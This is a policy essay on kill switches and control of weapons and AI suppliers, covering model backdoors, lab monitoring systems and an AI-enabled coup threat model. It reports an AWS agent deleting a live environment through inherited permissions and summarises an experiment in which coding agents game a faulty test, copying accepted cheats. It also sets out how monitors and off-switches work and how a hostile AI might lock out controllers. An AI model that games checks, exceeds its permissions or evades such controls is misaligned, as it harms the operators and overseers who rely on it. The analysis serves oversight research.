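The checks that protect ordinary software are of limited use for an AI model. A hash proves that the running model is the one the department tested, but nobody can read the weights the way a reviewer reads source code. A second team can't rebuild the model for comparison either, because training is expensive and two runs don't normally produce identical weights. Researchers with access to the weights can look for warning signs in a model's internal activity while it runs. This has worked on models in which the researchers had planted the behavior they were looking for, but it is much less certain to work on a model that someone else has tampered with.

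A department could also run important questions through models from two companies and have a person examine any disagreement. One saboteur would then be unlikely to control both answers. The method roughly doubles the computing required and produces many false alarms, since models that no one has sabotaged also disagree often, so it suits a target list better than a routine memo.

Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability introduced by Anthropic. This lack of evidence was enough to decide the legal question, because the government had to justify its actions, but it does not show that the tests would catch a well-hidden trigger. The experiments with planted triggers suggest that they might not.

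The government conceded, though, that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. After canceling Anthropic's contract, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, but OpenAI's models are just as hard to inspect, so its testers face the same problem with the next version they receive.

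In his memo, Michael also assumed that the order to sabotage Claude would come from Anthropic's leaders. A single engineer or an intruder with access to the training data might be able to plant a trigger without the leaders' knowledge. The company's internal rules determine whether a colleague would have to approve the change first, and the Pentagon's tests do not cover those rules.

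## AI agents with operator permissions: the Amazon outage and controls at AI laboratories

A company's internal rules also determine how much an AI agent can do without a colleague's approval. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running commands, editing files or operating other software. In December 2025, one of Amazon's agents reportedly deleted part of a live service without needing a second person's approval.

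### The Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power to other businesses. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system used by customers had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December, after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro's chosen fix was to "delete and recreate the environment," meaning the setup the system ran on. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times report.

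The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Employees also described another outage, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

Amazon blamed "user error," specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also said no customer had inquired about the interruption. Amazon called it brief but gave no duration of its own, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false."

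Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon did tell The Stack that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If another AI agent can be the peer, or if the rule does not cover agents, an agent may still get access to production without a second person's approval.

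### How both accounts can be true

In cloud computing, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. An agent that inherits its operator's role can carry out an action when

action ∈ P(role) and (a second person has approved it or the role needs no approval),

where P(role) is everything the role permits. If both accounts are accurate, the role in December permitted deletion and needed no approval. Amazon can then truthfully say that someone had misconfigured a role, and the newspaper's sources can truthfully say that an AI agent deleted a live system without a second person's consent. The human gate was a setting attached to the role. Whoever set up the role had removed the gate in advance, perhaps without noticing.

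Kiro's own request for authorization was also a setting that users could change. They choose which actions the agent may take without asking, so an engineer in a hurry can turn off the request for the actions that most need it.

Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same outage. An engineer with the same access could have caused it, but Amazon did not account for the engineer's judgment. Engineers often have permissions they never use, and one who came to fix a small fault would probably hesitate before deleting a live system. That hesitation is an informal safeguard that is not written into any policy. An agent may lack it and try whatever its role allows.

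Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common. One or two small outages can't establish a rate. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its target users to use Kiro every week. With such wide use, many outages would happen by chance while someone was using an AI tool. But coincidence is a poor explanation if the agent itself carried out the deletion.

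A safer arrangement gives the agent its own identity and only the permissions that the operator has and the task requires:

P(agent) = P(operator) ∩ P(task).

An engineer at a satellite company may be able to change the settings for a whole region because the job occasionally requires it. An agent that sorts fault reports for this engineer only needs to read them, but if it inherits the engineer's role, it can also impose a speed cap on an army. If the agent has a separate identity, it can be limited to reading reports, and the logs will also show whether the engineer or the agent made a change.

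### What the AI laboratories require of themselves

The companies that build the most capable models also rely heavily on them. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their internal approval requirements.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to its model weights, stricter change management and a list of the only programs that may run on certain computers. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy it, which would give the security team time to notice.

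These controls are meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government, and Anthropic conceded that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect." They make Claude harder to steal but don't restrict what it may do while working with an employee's permissions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, includes scenarios in which a model puts backdoors into code or poisons the training data of its successors. The listed safeguards include monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the main codebase. Monitoring can help people catch a bad change, but blocking the change until someone has reviewed it requires an approval rule.

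In a post of November 18, 2026, summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before release. The company said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and some other models until they met its standards.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a release, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This process can restrain a product team that wants to release too early, but it restrains the top executives only as far as the board is willing to.

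A release review approves a model once, but an agent running that model may then take thousands of actions a day. Once a model has passed the review for internal use, OpenAI's employees can run it with access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI says it monitors all internal uses that involve tools. The agent's permissions determine whether a person must approve a particular command, as they did at Amazon.

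### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks all of the company's research jobs in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an earlier alert that did not trigger the expected stop.

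*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the mechanism in more detail. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

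The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the halt order, so the full delay is

T = time to detect + time to decide + up to 35 seconds.

An agent that issued a command every two seconds could send 17 more after the order to stop. Stopping an agent's output also does not undo what it has already done. If it has told a server to delete an environment or a satellite network to lower a speed limit, somebody still has to reverse the change.

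The monitoring system can pause a job without waiting for a person, so OpenAI has given an automated system control of an off-switch in this setting. That seems reasonable, because a mistaken pause wastes computing time and is easy to undo. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs can't get output until it recovers. This part of the design would hardly suit a satellite operator serving an army's terminals, because an enemy could cut off all of them by crashing the control system.

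Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, while the company's public services have separate shutdown procedures. Control Room therefore presumably would not cover an OpenAI agent working at a weapons maker.

### Who has checked these controls

Outsiders have seen some of this evidence, but mostly not the approval rules themselves.

| Control | What it covers | What it leaves open | Outside scrutiny |
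|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-party authorization | Access to model weights | What a running model does with an employee's permissions | The evaluator METR read an unredacted risk report in 2025, which is not the same as testing the control |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | A model and its safeguards before wider use | Each action the model takes afterwards | Outside parties test the most capable models |
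| OpenAI's Control Room | Frontier research jobs | Public services, and commands already sent | The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own |

Anthropic sent its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and to an internal team of critics, and both could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should request one next time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's policy requires outside review only when Anthropic has heavily redacted the report on a "highly capable" model.

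OpenAI brought in outside organizations after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CrowdStrike was helping to review the incident, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing how the model had behaved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A lapse at Anthropic shows why listed controls need checking. For eleven months, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on a channel that contractors used, though they ran elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. The lapse affected 133 million chats, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As with Amazon's second approval, the safeguard depended on a configuration that did not cover every route.

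### When the second approver is tired

Even if a weapons vendor closes such gaps and requires a colleague to approve every change an agent makes, the rule works only if the colleague reviews the changes carefully, and the little evidence available on this is discouraging. In a survey of 1,100 developers published in January 2026 and cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-scanning tool and benefits from such findings. But people also tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share who always check could be below 48%.

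The survey covers developers checking code that they or their tools had just written. A second approver, who did not request the change and may not know its purpose, has a harder job. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his clients complain of "lazy engineering," in which developers under pressure to deliver faster give the AI too much freedom, and code that passes a small test then fails in the full system.

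Human review becomes less reliable when agents produce changes faster than people can read them. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change can read 48 in an eight-hour day. If agents produce 96, the reviewer has to skim or let half go through unread. If a careful reading catches 80% of harmful changes, carefully reading only half of the changes would catch 40%, even though the records would show human approval for all of them.

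Harmful changes are also rare, which makes it hard for reviewers to stay alert. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 48 a day will see one about every 21 working days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. Many of those will have the same wording and come from the same agent.

A company can keep people attentive by asking them to approve fewer commands. An agent could restart a server or correct a spelling mistake on its own, while a command to delete an environment or restrict a region would wait for a person. The company would have to classify commands outside the agent, in software that the agent can't edit, because an agent classifying its own commands could make a mistake.

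### When the approver reads a summary

Reviewers with too much to read will naturally ask an AI for a summary. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, expects testers overwhelmed by AI-written code to use AI to keep up, and predicts more outages as a result.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe failures in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

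In this incident, unlike the one in December, the agent only advised, and a person decided and acted. But that person had no better information than the agent, so the human check did not prevent the incident. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the site's infrastructure, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to internal documents obtained by CNBC. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

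An approver who relies on a summary is in much the same position as the Bybit signers, who approved what a web page showed them. The danger is greatest when the agent that proposes a change also writes the summary. It might write that it will "refresh the environment to clear a configuration error," which sounds harmless but could be an honest description of deleting it.

Ordinary software can show an approver the exact command, the number of devices it will reach and whether a backup exists, without needing a language model to describe them. An approver who saw that a command would delete a live environment would probably have asked why.

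### When the approver is another AI

An AI reviewer does not get tired and can read every line of every change. OpenAI already depends on such reviewers for monitoring. The headings in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list four automated layers before any human response, including a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Automated review is probably the only way to monitor so much activity, but it means that people mostly see what the AI layers pass on.

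An AI approver, however, does not meet the NIST definition of dual authorization, which requires two authorized people. If one agent proposes a command and another approves it, no person has agreed to it. The two agents may also not be independent. If they run on the same model, a faulty or tampered version from the supplier would affect both. If they act under one engineer's account, that engineer can supply both approvals.

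Experiments can partly measure how much agents fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem included tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it got its code past the faulty test anyway, for instance by making the program return the wrong answer the test expected.

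In many of the experiments, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, in which automated labels marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. The results below all come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the conditions varied between experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
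| Its own task, an empty record and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning about the faulty test | 82% |
| The same warning and a cheat with no label | 20% |

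These agents' failures were correlated. If two agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, both will cheat on about one task in 200. If both have seen an accepted cheat and each then cheats 94% of the time, both will cheat on 88% of tasks. Adding a third agent that reads the same record would help very little.

The jump from 7% to 44% is almost as troubling, because a sentence about how acceptance worked was enough to cause it, without a bad example. Companies routinely tell agents that a change will go out once its tests pass. In a direct comparison within one experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading the sentence, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

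Cheating also spread among agents that had no example of an accepted cheat. Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw unlabeled work from six neighbors. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. Warnings helped most when they came before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheater's unlabeled work, but 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

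The experiment with an AI reviewer is the most relevant to the second approver, and its result is better than the abstract implies. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats even though it ran on the same model as the workers, so sharing a model did not make it share their failure. With a sample this size, the true approval rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The reviewer did not stop other agents from cheating. Of the 172 workers who then saw the rejected cheat in the record, 59 (34%) also cheated. Vaid reads this as evidence that rejection gives only partial protection. However, the main text includes no comparison group for this experiment, and agents in another experiment cheated at a higher rate with an empty record and the sentence about acceptance. Seeing the rejected cheats may therefore explain only part of the 34%. The same reviewer would probably have blocked nearly all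 of the 59 new cheats if it had judged them too.

### How far the experiments carry over

Vaid tested agents that write code, and the reviewer had an easy standard to apply because code aimed at a particular test breaks a written rule and the violation is visible in the code. An order to cap the speed of terminals in one country can be correct in form and come from an authorized account, so a reviewer would have to know about the war to see anything wrong. A low error rate on forbidden code is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI would judge such an order.

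The tasks also gave agents no honest way to pass. Real work usually offers one, which should make cheating less tempting. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. About 80% of the agents ran on the same model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI, so a company can't assume that one supplier's models are safe. Language models also judged which submissions were cheats, although a separate detector had to agree.

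The effect of a shared history should carry over to agents at a vendor, which may read the same code repository, incident tickets and log of past approvals. If one agent marks a routine change as an emergency to avoid the second approval, and the system lets it through, the others can find that example and follow it. An approving agent that consults the log for precedents might follow it too, but this is a guess, because the experiment did not vary what the reviewer had seen.

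Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to warn the others before the work is accepted. It would also make sense for the second approver to be a different company's model that sees the original command, not the first agent's account of it, and doesn't see earlier approvals. The benefit of using a different model is uncertain because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

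There is very little public evidence of how defense contractors use agents on their own networks. Anthropic could not supply much, because as of February 2026 it did not monitor how people used Claude on military networks. The Pentagon's certification program doesn't require dual authorization even for human administrators, so a contractor's certification doesn't show that a second person must approve an agent's actions. An army that wants to know whether an agent at its supplier could restrict a weapon would have to ask which role the agent uses and whether anyone besides its operator must approve its actions.

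## Proposals to add, divide or remove off-switches

Some proposals would add off-switches to weapons that lack them, some would divide control of the switch among several people or institutions, and others would take control away from the supplier altogether. An army may want someone to be able to disable its tanks after an enemy captures them, but if it distrusts its supplier's engineers, or their AI agents, it will want them to have no way of restricting its weapons.

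### Expiry dates for captured weapons

In the summer of 2014, the militant group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul along with three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. It then used these weapons to seize the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued that designers should consider a way to disable such weapons remotely, as owners could already do with stolen iPhones.

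In the simplest version, each weapon has an expiry date. Satellites send a coded signal that postpones the date, and the weapon checks the signal's digital signature before accepting it. Renewal is automatic unless someone reports the weapon stolen. The signals then stop, and the weapon shuts down on its expiry date. Zittrain cited the locks on American nuclear weapons as evidence that the technology works. He also mentioned another analyst's idea of using GPS to make a missile useless outside one theater of war.

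A first-person post in Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, apparently by Zittrain, suggests that a tank might need a new code every six months or so, received by satellite or entered by hand. That would have been too slow in Mosul, where ISIS took the Mosul dam about two months after the city. If the tanks' expiry dates had been spread evenly over six months, only a third of the tanks would have stopped by then. Weekly codes would have stopped them all, but also the Iraqi army's own tanks whenever jamming blocked the signal for more than a week. Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* raised a similar problem with Zittrain, that battlefields rarely have the phone towers and internet connections a phone's kill switch needs. He replied that some military hardware, such as drones, already depends on links to a distant base.

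Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. Countries receiving the weapons would have the least to fear if they held it themselves, though a government that is losing cities to insurgents could lose the key as well. If the supplier held it, weapons would become "a service rather than a product," and he expected many buyers to go elsewhere. The UN Security Council could also hold it and use it only after a vote. He thought Russia or China would usually veto, but the Council had already united behind an arms embargo on al Qaeda and ISIS. The veto would protect buyers if the Council had to vote to disable a weapon, but if it had to vote to renew a weapon's authorization, a single permanent member could disarm the buyer.

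He raised most of the other objections himself. The switch might fail when its owner needed it, or an enemy might hack it and use it against the owner. Tank designers accepted a higher risk of theft by letting tanks start without a key, because crews lose keys in battle. Governments reassured by a switch might export more weapons, which would leave everyone worse off if thieves learned to bypass it. The Starshield cap of October 2026 has given buyers another reason to refuse a switch that the supplier controls.

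### Time and location locks for portable missiles

The case for a lock is stronger for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS), because one person can carry a missile that threatens an airliner. The United States gave several hundred Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in the 1980s. It later offered $100,000 or more for each one returned but recovered only a few dozen, according to Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015).

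Anthony Cordesman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed adding a small chip that would disable a missile if it left a permitted area or passed a set date. The location lock would be hard to build because the missile's battery provides so little time to find a position. A Stinger's battery, for example, lies inert for years and then supplies power for 45 seconds, and operators learn to activate, track and fire within ten. A GPS receiver that has been switched off in storage can take 15 minutes to find its position. An expiry date would be much easier to build, because the receiver can read the time from a satellite in less than a millisecond.

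Small Arms Survey compared several places to put the control.

| Location of the control | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | A GPS receiver checks the launch site | Slow start, or an extra battery to keep the receiver on standby |
| Gripstock, the reusable firing handle | It compares the time with a stored expiry date and sends the missile faulty guidance if the date has passed | The handle needs a trusted source of time and protection against tampering |
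| Battery | Its seals or timer fail after one to five years | Militants have already run old missiles on improvised power supplies |
| Friend-or-foe unit on the operator's belt | It passes on a new expiry date when it receives its identification codes, which change every few days | Designers would have to alter the launcher so that it could not fire without the unit |

A thief could wire around a lock that only permits or blocks firing. The Survey therefore suggests withholding something the missile needs to hit its target, such as the data its guidance system uses to move the fins. But Cordesman's colleague Aram Nerguizian predicted that people who got hold of such weapons would quickly learn to disable or fool the chips.

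Engineers can probably solve these problems more easily than governments can agree on who keeps the equipment that extends the expiry date. If the supplier keeps it, the buyer needs the supplier's consent in every long war, but a buyer that stores it at the same depot as the missiles risks losing both to thieves.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms-exporting states, has agreed to put "launch control features" into new designs of shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles as the technology becomes available, provided they don't make the missile less effective for its legal user. In 2015, the Survey knew of no model with a secure control. The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* has since reported that the Grom missiles Poland sold to Georgia had some kind of coded lock. This makes it hard to argue that such locks are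 impractical, though it doesn't show how well this one would resist a skilled thief. The War Zone also mentions long-standing, unconfirmed rumors that American officials could remotely ground Pakistan's F-16s.

Expiry dates would suit missiles that governments give to rebel groups. SIPRI describes government transfers as a major source of these groups' missiles, and perhaps the largest. A government that arms rebels wants the missiles to work this year but not in ten years. A fixed expiry date achieves this without a satellite link that someone could use to disable the missiles early.

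### Who may shut down an AI, and why

In 2026, members of Congress proposed similar switches for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more bills from September, one called the AI Emergency Button Act and another that would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents.

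The government had already forced one shutdown without such a law. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive because it concluded that the guardrails on Anthropic's two most powerful models could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so the models went offline worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The company said the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators and present in competing models. Lieu, who cosponsored the July bill, complained that officials had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options" and had to improvise with a trade rule.

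In October the legal scholar Kevin Frazier and his coauthor Lisa Klaassen wrote that it is "dangerously unclear" who should be able to order an AI shut down, what the order would stop and when it would be justified (Frazier, 2026, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*). In the June directive, for example, a trade agency gave the order, it cut off Americans as well as foreigners, and the company disputed the grounds.

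A shutdown order would be especially awkward for armed forces because it could stop some of their AI tools and not others. An order to Anthropic would immediately stop any military contractor's tool that used Claude through the company's cloud, but it would not affect the Pentagon's own copies of Claude, which Anthropic can't reach.

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the Lieu bill, arguing in the Washington Examiner that "good science fiction makes for bad policy" (*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026). A 2024 proposal would put renewable licenses on AI chips, much like Zittrain's expiry dates for tanks. According to Slashdot's summary, it came with a warning that a badly built switch could become a target for criminals.

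### Dividing command of military AI

A switch is less dangerous if no one person can use it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this principle to military AI. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse or alert others. Davidson and his colleagues worry that AI systems that obey one person would remove that obstacle. Such a system might also have a "secret loyalty," meaning someone has covertly trained it to serve their interests.

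They recommend that no individual be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Armed forces should buy from several AI developers, and different teams at each developer should control different stages of training. At least two people should review all code. The authors regard senior executives as the most serious insider threat, so these controls must apply to them too. Such a rule at SpaceX would have required Musk to get someone else's agreement before restricting a customer.

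The report also proposes contracts that let both the government and the AI company veto especially dangerous deployments. This would restrain a government that wanted to misuse AI, but it is close to what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. The effect of shared control depends on which action needs both parties' consent:

- If a service runs only while A and B both consent, either of them can shut it down.
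- If a restriction takes effect only when A and B both consent, neither can shut the service down alone.

A contract could combine the two by letting the company veto a system before it enters service and requiring joint consent for any later restriction. An army could then rely on the system in a war, but the company could no longer stop a government that turned a fielded system against its own citizens, which is the danger the authors most want to prevent.

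They acknowledge that anyone attempting a coup might remove some of these controls, but still expect the controls to deter opportunists, who would act only if they happened to find power easy to seize.

### Bills and contract rules

Several American measures would make the military less dependent on any one supplier, including the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026. Section 3 would require a very senior Pentagon official to approve each high-consequence use of AI in writing. The official would first have to ensure that trained operators had clear procedures for switching the system off, that the department kept adequate logs, and that it had a fallback in case the system failed or was compromised. A fallback would also soften the effect of a supplier's cutoff, whatever the supplier's reasons.

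The House and Senate versions of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 both contain right-to-repair provisions, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Both also make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts, which would let the government use a contractor's technical data for its own purposes and share it with a competing company. The Senate version gives narrower rights and doesn't address how they would apply to subcontractors. Such rights could gradually end a supplier's control over repairs to a jet or a truck, but a satellite operator can still impose a speed cap however much data its customer holds.

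The 2026 defense act directs intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary technology, but Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes that agencies don't have to use them. A separate Senate bill covers cloud and AI companies with Pentagon contracts worth at least $50 million in any of the previous five fiscal years. It would require competitive awards that promote resilience and reserve government data for the government's use, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*.

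A rule against unilateral cutoffs could forbid a provider from changing the speed, coverage or access of listed military terminals without the government's written consent. It would need an exception for emergencies such as a failing satellite. The rule alone would limit only the provider's authority. Limiting its custody too would require the network to reject any change to those terminals that lacked a government signature, and someone outside the company to check that the provider's administrators could not turn this requirement off.

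### Buyers who want no outside control

Six days after Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield links, the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point (2026) wrote on social media that most Western weapons come with a "kill switch." By this it meant any critical dependency, including software updates, encryption keys, targeting data, and permission to fire. The company said its own drones and missiles had an open architecture and that no vendor could control them remotely. Fire Point profits from the fear of kill switches, and its definition is so broad that almost every modern weapon has one, but the dependencies it lists are real.

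An open architecture uses published connections between components, so a buyer can replace one company's radio or guidance computer with another's. This helps only if a substitute exists. Ukraine could fit a different satellite terminal to a drone, but in November it had no real alternative to SpaceX's services. Eutelsat's OneWeb is a much smaller low-orbit network, and the European Union's planned network, IRIS², is not yet in service. The owner of a second network would also have its own interests, so the main benefit would come from fitting a drone with both terminals. The drone would then keep its link unless both owners cut it off, but it would be heavier and more expensive.

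National software rights go further by letting a country run its own code, as Israel can on its F-35s. A country that takes over the code must also find its faults, test each release and guard the signing key. With only a few qualified engineers, it will struggle to separate their duties, and one of them may end up with more unchecked power than anyone at the supplier had.

Making weapons fully independent of outside parties would also remove the protection that Ukraine used when it had SpaceX cut off the Starlink terminals on Russian drones. If no outside party can disable a drone, whoever captures it will be able to use it.

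### A hostile AI and the central vendor

These proposals were mostly designed with human thieves, presidents and executives in mind. Whether to centralize control would matter more if a hostile AI had gained access to a vendor's systems, and there are strong arguments both for and against centralizing it.

The argument against a central vendor is that it would make a whole army easier to disarm. Without one, an AI would have to break into hundreds of separate systems with different software, logins and staff, and one failed attempt could alert the rest. A central vendor has already built a trusted channel to every device for its own convenience. Whoever controls that channel can send a valid command to every device at once, or hide a change in an update and wait for a war. Forethought argues similarly that if one project supplied all of a government's AI, that project would be a "single point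 of failure," and any secret loyalty or security flaw would reach every system, including military ones. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone that a coup has already succeeded.

The opposing argument is that an attack through one channel is easier to stop than attacks in hundreds of places. A large vendor can afford round-the-clock security staff, separate approvers and complete logs. It can notice patterns across its customers that no single customer would see, and it can revoke a compromised system's credentials within seconds. If the same AI had spread to machines run by hundreds of separate owners, nobody could switch them all off.

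Parts of this second argument come from different sources. Lieu's bill is based on the assumption that developers are the ones who can stop their systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt anything from one request to a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that agents need. Forethought concedes that centralizing AI development could allow more spending on safety and make it harder for a foreign power, or an AI, to steal a model.

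The best evidence for this side is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which examined what American officials could do if a company did not act. It found that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut an AI's electricity quickly. Officials would first have to find the machines and would probably have to go to court. Even if they cut the power, backup generators might keep the AI running, as on-site power did for data centers that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

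The two sides disagree partly about whether the AI could reach the off-switch. Bambauer and Nguyen describe a scenario they regard as science fiction, in which an AI locks out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. MuleSoft says its kill order holds even if an agent tries to evade it. That is plausible if the agent has no rights over the system that issues the order, but an agent that administers that system would control the switch.

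They also make different assumptions about how independently the alternatives would fail. Suppose a hostile AI has a 2% chance of breaking into a central vendor in a given year, and the vendor's staff stop four out of five such attacks. The chance of losing every weapon is then 0.4%. Suppose instead that ten smaller operators each control a tenth of the weapons, face a 5% chance of a break-in and stop only two attacks in five. Each then has a 3% chance of losing its weapons. There is a 26% chance that at least one operator fails, and the expected loss is more than seven times as high as with the central vendor. But if their failures are independent, they will almost never all fail together. An army that could survive losing a tenth of its weapons, but not all of them, might reasonably choose the ten operators.

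That advantage disappears if the operators share a weakness. Forethought warns that separate organizations can still have a single point of failure if they all rely on one developer's AI. In the example, a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that disables all ten would make total loss more likely than under the central vendor, where the chance is 0.4%.

The sides also differ on whether switching off is safe. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare AI shutdown to the emergency systems that halt a refinery when conditions become hazardous. A halted refinery is usually safer than a running one, but soldiers whose satellite link goes dead are in more danger. If a vendor had to shut down its whole network to stop a hostile AI, the shutdown would disable the weapons, so an AI that aimed to disable them could succeed just by being noticed. The case for a central off-switch is therefore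 much stronger where the vendor can cut off the AI and leave the service running, or where each weapon can fall back on trusted software already stored on it.
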